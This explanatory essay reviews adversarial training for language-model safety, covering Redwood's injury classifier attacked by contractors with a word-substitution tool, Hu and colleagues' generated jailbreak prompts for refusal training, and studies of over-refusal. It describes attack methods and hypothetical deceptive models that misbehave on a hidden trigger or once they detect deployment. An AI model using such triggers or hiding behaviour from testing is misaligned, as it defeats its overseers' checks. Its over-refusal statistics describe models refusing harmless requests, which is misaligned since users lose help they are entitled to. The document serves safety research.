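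Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them, although no simple program can. They assumed that people could reliably judge any example but could not check every one. For example, developers might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions once the model was in use.

The original training set contained 166,210 snippets, each made up of an opening and a continuation, and about 10% of them contained injuries. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked the classifier in three rounds:

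1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these snippets. The researchers kept only versions that the classifier accepted and had people label them. This added 12,514 examples, but only 21% of them contained injuries.
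3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words. When they clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

The tool ran a search guided by the model's score, and a person judged whether the altered text still described an injury. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on all the data so far. They removed as many original snippets as they added, so the training set stayed the same size. By the end, about 11% of it came from attacks.

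They also made the filter very strict, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. The table shows how the four classifiers did on 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries. The last column shows how often people preferred the filtered system's sentence to an unfiltered one. Ties count as half, so 50% means no loss of quality.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered sentence |
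|---|---|---|---|
| Original snippets | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus attacks written by hand | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus attacks written with the tool | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The original classifier accepted about 73,000 snippets and missed two injuries, a failure rate of about 0.003%. Finding a failure by testing random snippets would therefore require checking more than 30,000 accepted ones on average, and Redwood estimates that labelling that many would cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found a failure in 13 minutes on average, at a cost of about $8.

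Most of that advantage came from deliberately looking for failures. Contractors without the tool needed 20 minutes on average, so the tool made them only about 1.5 times as fast. Against the final classifier, they needed 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it, so adversarial training had roughly doubled the time an attack took in both cases.

The remaining failures also seemed less serious. In one attack on the original classifier, a character with an injured hand says it is fine, and the continuation reveals that it is the character's only hand. One of the worst attacks in a small sample against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. The evidence for this trend is weak because a single researcher rated only ten attacks on each classifier, though without knowing which classifier each attack targeted. When the researchers themselves attacked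 the classifiers, they found failures involving direct injuries that the contractors had missed.

### Why the gains were limited

Adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary snippets, but the test was too small to detect a modest one. With only two missed injuries per 100,000 snippets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000. The false-alarm rate was measured much more precisely and changed by only a few percentage points.

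In episode 17 of the AXRP podcast, Daniel Ziegler called the results a little disappointing. The team had hoped to reduce failures on ordinary inputs by several factors of ten, but in hindsight he did not find it surprising that this hadn't happened. The attacks looked quite different from ordinary snippets, so training on them gave the classifier little practice with the rare injuries it missed in normal use. Kaushik and colleagues had found something similar in question answering, where training on adversarial questions mainly helped models answer other adversarial questions.

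The contractors' incentives may have made the training examples less useful. They had to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they often wrote borderline cases. Many also found a simple trick and reused it, and Redwood's researchers updated the classifier only once during the final round. The researchers later thought frequent updates would have forced contractors to look for new weaknesses, as happened in the 20 rounds that Wallace and colleagues ran. They also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would protect it from similar attacks but not from injuries described in other ways.

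The classifier's size, 304 million parameters, was another limit. Ziegler and colleagues think many failures happened because it didn't understand the text well enough. More examples might not have helped a model of that size. They expected larger models to do much better but to have the same kind of problem, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

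Ziegler said that the two measures, failures on ordinary inputs and resistance to attack, loosely correspond to two ways in which a future system might hide bad behaviour. It might fail at random, so rarely that the failures would probably not show up in testing but would in widespread use. Or it might wait for a clear sign that it was no longer in training, which resembles an input from a new distribution.

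An adversary may have no way to find the input that triggers a model's misbehaviour. In an example from the paper, quoted in AXRP, a model misbehaves when a hash of its input (a scrambled string of bits calculated from the text) starts with 80 zeros. That would happen about once in $10^{24}$ inputs, too rarely to matter in practice, but a trigger of 35 zeros would occur about once in 34 billion. Changing one word of the input changes the whole hash, so testing nearby inputs doesn't show that a failure is close. But someone who could read the rule from the model's parameters could find a failing input without running the model billions of times.

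### Prompts that the training set does not cover

Developers want chat models to refuse dangerous requests however people word them. Earlier adversarial training mostly improved the search for the worst nearby variant of each training example. Hu and colleagues also worked on the training data's poor coverage, which they blame for failures on translated or past-tense requests.

To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues started with harmful replies and looked for prompts likely to lead to them. An ordinary language model gives the probability of a reply $y$ given a prompt $x$, so it isn't suited to working backwards from reply to prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so if it is given a reply and a blank for the prompt, it can propose prompts that would naturally come before that reply.

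They used 100 kinds of harmful behaviour from a public collection and generated 1,000 prompts for each. They tried these prompts on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 for each behaviour that had produced the most harmful replies. In training, they then searched for a change $\delta$ to the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model, in order to make the following quantity as large as possible:

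$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta).$$

Here $r$ is a refusal and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for each reply. If the harmful reply had a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.1, the value would be about 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this value, for example to about −4.5 if the harmful reply's probability fell to 0.01 and the refusal's rose to 0.9. A second term in the training objective penalises changes to the model's replies in ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

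Hu and colleagues tested the method on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from a different collection and five kinds of automated attack. In the table, an attack counts as successful if it produces a harmful reply. The second column counts a request if any of the five attacks succeeded. Compliance is measured on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain words or topics that might look dangerous. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

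| Training | Any attack succeeds | Attack with generated prompts succeeds | Compliance with harmless prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100% | 98% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 94% | 92% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| MixAT | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Generated prompts, no search for $\delta$ | 88% | 23% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
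| Generated prompts and search | 36% | 32% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

The method substantially improved worst-case robustness and left general knowledge unchanged. Both parts of the method were needed. Without the search for $\delta$, the model resisted generated prompts, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request still succeeded 88% of the time.

Hu and colleagues found similar robustness gains on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba. With their method, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of the requests, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for continuous adversarial training. The model lost a little general ability. Its score fell from 78.9% to 77.3% on MMLU and from 86.2% to 81.6% on an easy set of science questions.

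Much of the new method's advantage on Llama3-8B comes from one attack, which generates prompts with the same technique that Hu and colleagues used to make their training data. On the other four attacks, the success rates against MixAT add up to 10%, so at most 10 of the 100 requests got through. At least 8 got through the new method, because one of the four attacks succeeded that often. The harmful requests in the test came from a different collection than those in training, so the model had not simply memorised them. But the main comparison leaves out translations and past-tense prompts, the two plainly worded attacks that motivated the work. It is therefore stronger evidence that the model resists prompts from this generator than that it resists ordinary rewording.

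Some direct evidence suggests that coverage matters. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the generated-prompt attack fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance with harmless prompts stayed near 40%. With compliance held equal, the model resisted 78% of attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts and 39% after training on the 16 least effective. Even with one effective prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46%.

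Hu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of covering the natural distribution of harmful prompts. However, they chose the 16 prompts by testing them on the model they were protecting, so the selection was itself a search for that model's weaknesses. Training also has little to correct when a prompt fails to produce a harmful reply even from an unprotected model. The experiment shows that effective prompts are more useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from their being natural.

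They also prove a bound on the error from replacing real prompts with generated ones. If the robust loss on any example is between $-M$ and $M$, the average robust loss on the two kinds of prompt differs by at most

$$2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a given reply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages are at most 0.2 apart. At $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 2, which is true of any two averages between −1 and 1. So the theorem is useful only if the generator is close to real language in this demanding sense. It justifies looking for better generators, but it can't certify a model unless someone can estimate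 $\varepsilon$.

New defences also tend to look less robust once other researchers attack them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that pursuing better scores without rigorous, standardised tests encouraged makeshift defences. Later evaluations exposed flaws in most of them. A success rate of 36% across five attacks is therefore a lower bound on what a stronger attack could achieve.

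### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. This mattered little for Redwood's story filter. It rejected about half of the proposed sentences, but the system could draw another, so people noticed almost no loss of quality. A chat model can't replace a user's question with a different one, so if it wrongly refuses, the user gets no help.

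On Llama3-8B, all four methods that searched for worst-case changes or prompts during training reduced compliance with harmless prompts, from 66% to between 44% and 46%. In the experiment without the search for $\delta$, compliance was 54%. This suggests that the search accounts for part of the drop in compliance, as well as much of the protection. Circuit breakers, a method that redirects the internal activity associated with harmful replies, left compliance at 67%, but its training data included XSTest prompts, so its score may not carry over to other harmless requests.

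XSTest deliberately uses prompts that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, so a drop of 20 percentage points on it does not mean that a model will refuse an additional 20% of all user requests. If 1 in 100 everyday requests resembled an XSTest prompt, the same drop would add about 20 refusals per 10,000 requests. The effect on typical performance depends on how often such requests occur, which varies between groups of users. People who write crime fiction or work in medicine might encounter these refusals much more often.

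Developers can adjust the trade-off between robustness and compliance with harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the term that preserves ordinary replies and the number of steps in the search for $\delta$. With settings that kept compliance close to the original model's, their method was about as robust as earlier forms of adversarial training. Better training can therefore achieve the same robustness with fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but the most robust models in these experiments still refused more of them.

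Comparisons between different models show no such trade-off. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined more than 7 million replies from 21 models with publicly available parameters to prompts from four collections. Other language models labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts a model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts it answered unsafely. Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, practically zero. The table gives five examples from a collection of harmless prompts that look risky and toxic prompts for comparison.

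| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can refuse harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both. But the lack of correlation across models doesn't show that more safety training would leave over-refusal unchanged in any one model, because two opposite patterns can cancel out if both are present. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which tends to make harmful compliance and over-refusal rise and fall together, and the comparison between Qwen and Airavata fits this pattern. Models also differ in how cautious they are when unsure, which makes one rate rise as the other falls, as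 in the comparison between Llama and DeepSeek.

With only 21 models, the data are also compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal rates hardly depended on the judging model, but harmful compliance rates varied substantially between judges. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial training, since the models differ in their data, design and developers. The Llama3-8B experiment is therefore better evidence of what adversarial training does to a particular model, while the audit is better evidence that low over-refusal and low harmful compliance can occur together.

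Over-refusal figures from different studies are hard to compare. In the audit, Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but Hu and colleagues report that a model of the same name complied with only 66% of prompts on the same test. A difference this large probably reflects how the two studies scored replies, so only changes within a study are informative.

Some over-refusal may come from gaps in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond when someone expressed pride in their Jewish identity. Al Hasan and Biswas cite earlier work on toxicity classifiers, which often treat the names of groups as signs of harm because of skewed training data. If safety examples mention a group mostly in hateful prompts, the group's name is confounded with hateful intent, and the data lacks harmless prompts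 about the group. Adding more attacks would not fill this gap. A developer would need to add harmless examples with the same words and check that a model trained on them still refused the hateful prompts.

### Errors that developers can see

Alignment researchers disagree about how much adversarial training can contribute to safety. Alex Ray has argued that it mainly makes models more capable. Developers notice predictable mistakes and train on them, which makes the model more useful, but mistakes that nobody has noticed remain. Many papers on bounded perturbations also promised benefits for safety or alignment, and Ray thinks nearly all of those promises were wrong.

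Ray conjectures that adversarial training removes some adversarial failures and adds others of a different kind. In support, Ray notes that training against one attack often gives little protection against another. Ray still expects the method to be of some use in machine learning, and accepts that a strong enough adversary with a wide enough range of inputs might eventually make a model very robust.

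Some researchers see adversarial training as a way to tell a model which features to ignore. In a December 2021 LessWrong post, Beth Barnes distinguished several purposes the method might serve. One is to correct a model that has learned an accidental pattern in its data. The most useful examples for this are ones where the pattern and the intended feature disagree, even if the resulting mistake would be harmless. Another purpose is to prevent accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to detect an oncoming vehicle. For that, developers need to find the mistakes with the worst consequences.

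Barnes also considered a model that has learned a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well in training because that serves the goal. To make such a model misbehave, an adversarial input would have to imitate a situation in which the model could gain by misbehaving. An input that succeeded would reveal a strategy the model already had, rather than an error of the kind adversarial photographs reveal. Training on such inputs might remove the strategy, but it might also teach the model to recognise the imitation, much as Redwood's classifier may have learned to recognise the contractors' style.

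In a reply to Barnes, another researcher gave an example very similar to the dog classifier and its artefact. Once the model has learned from an adversary's examples to ignore the artefact, it can use more of its capacity to recognise dogs. This supports Ray's claim that adversarial training can make a model more capable, but here it also makes the model do what its developers intended.

Barnes discussed a harder case, a classifier that doesn't count a shooting as an injury. The model might not know that bullets hurt people. Or it might know this but treat only wounds from swords and knives as the injuries its developers care about, because nearly all the injuries in its training data were like that. If the second explanation is right, the training data has a gap, and adding examples with guns should correct the error. Barnes was inclined to think that this second problem would shrink even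 without such examples as models became better at guessing what people want.

The injury classifier is a small test of Ray's conjecture about new failures. The final version resisted most attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions, and the attacks that fooled it worked nearly as well on those earlier versions. Most of its remaining failures had therefore been there from the start, which is evidence that training removed more failures than it added. The results fit Ray's other concern better, since contractors using the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour. Training on the attacks also did not make the classifier noticeably better at ordinary snippets, which it should have done if the method mainly increased capability.
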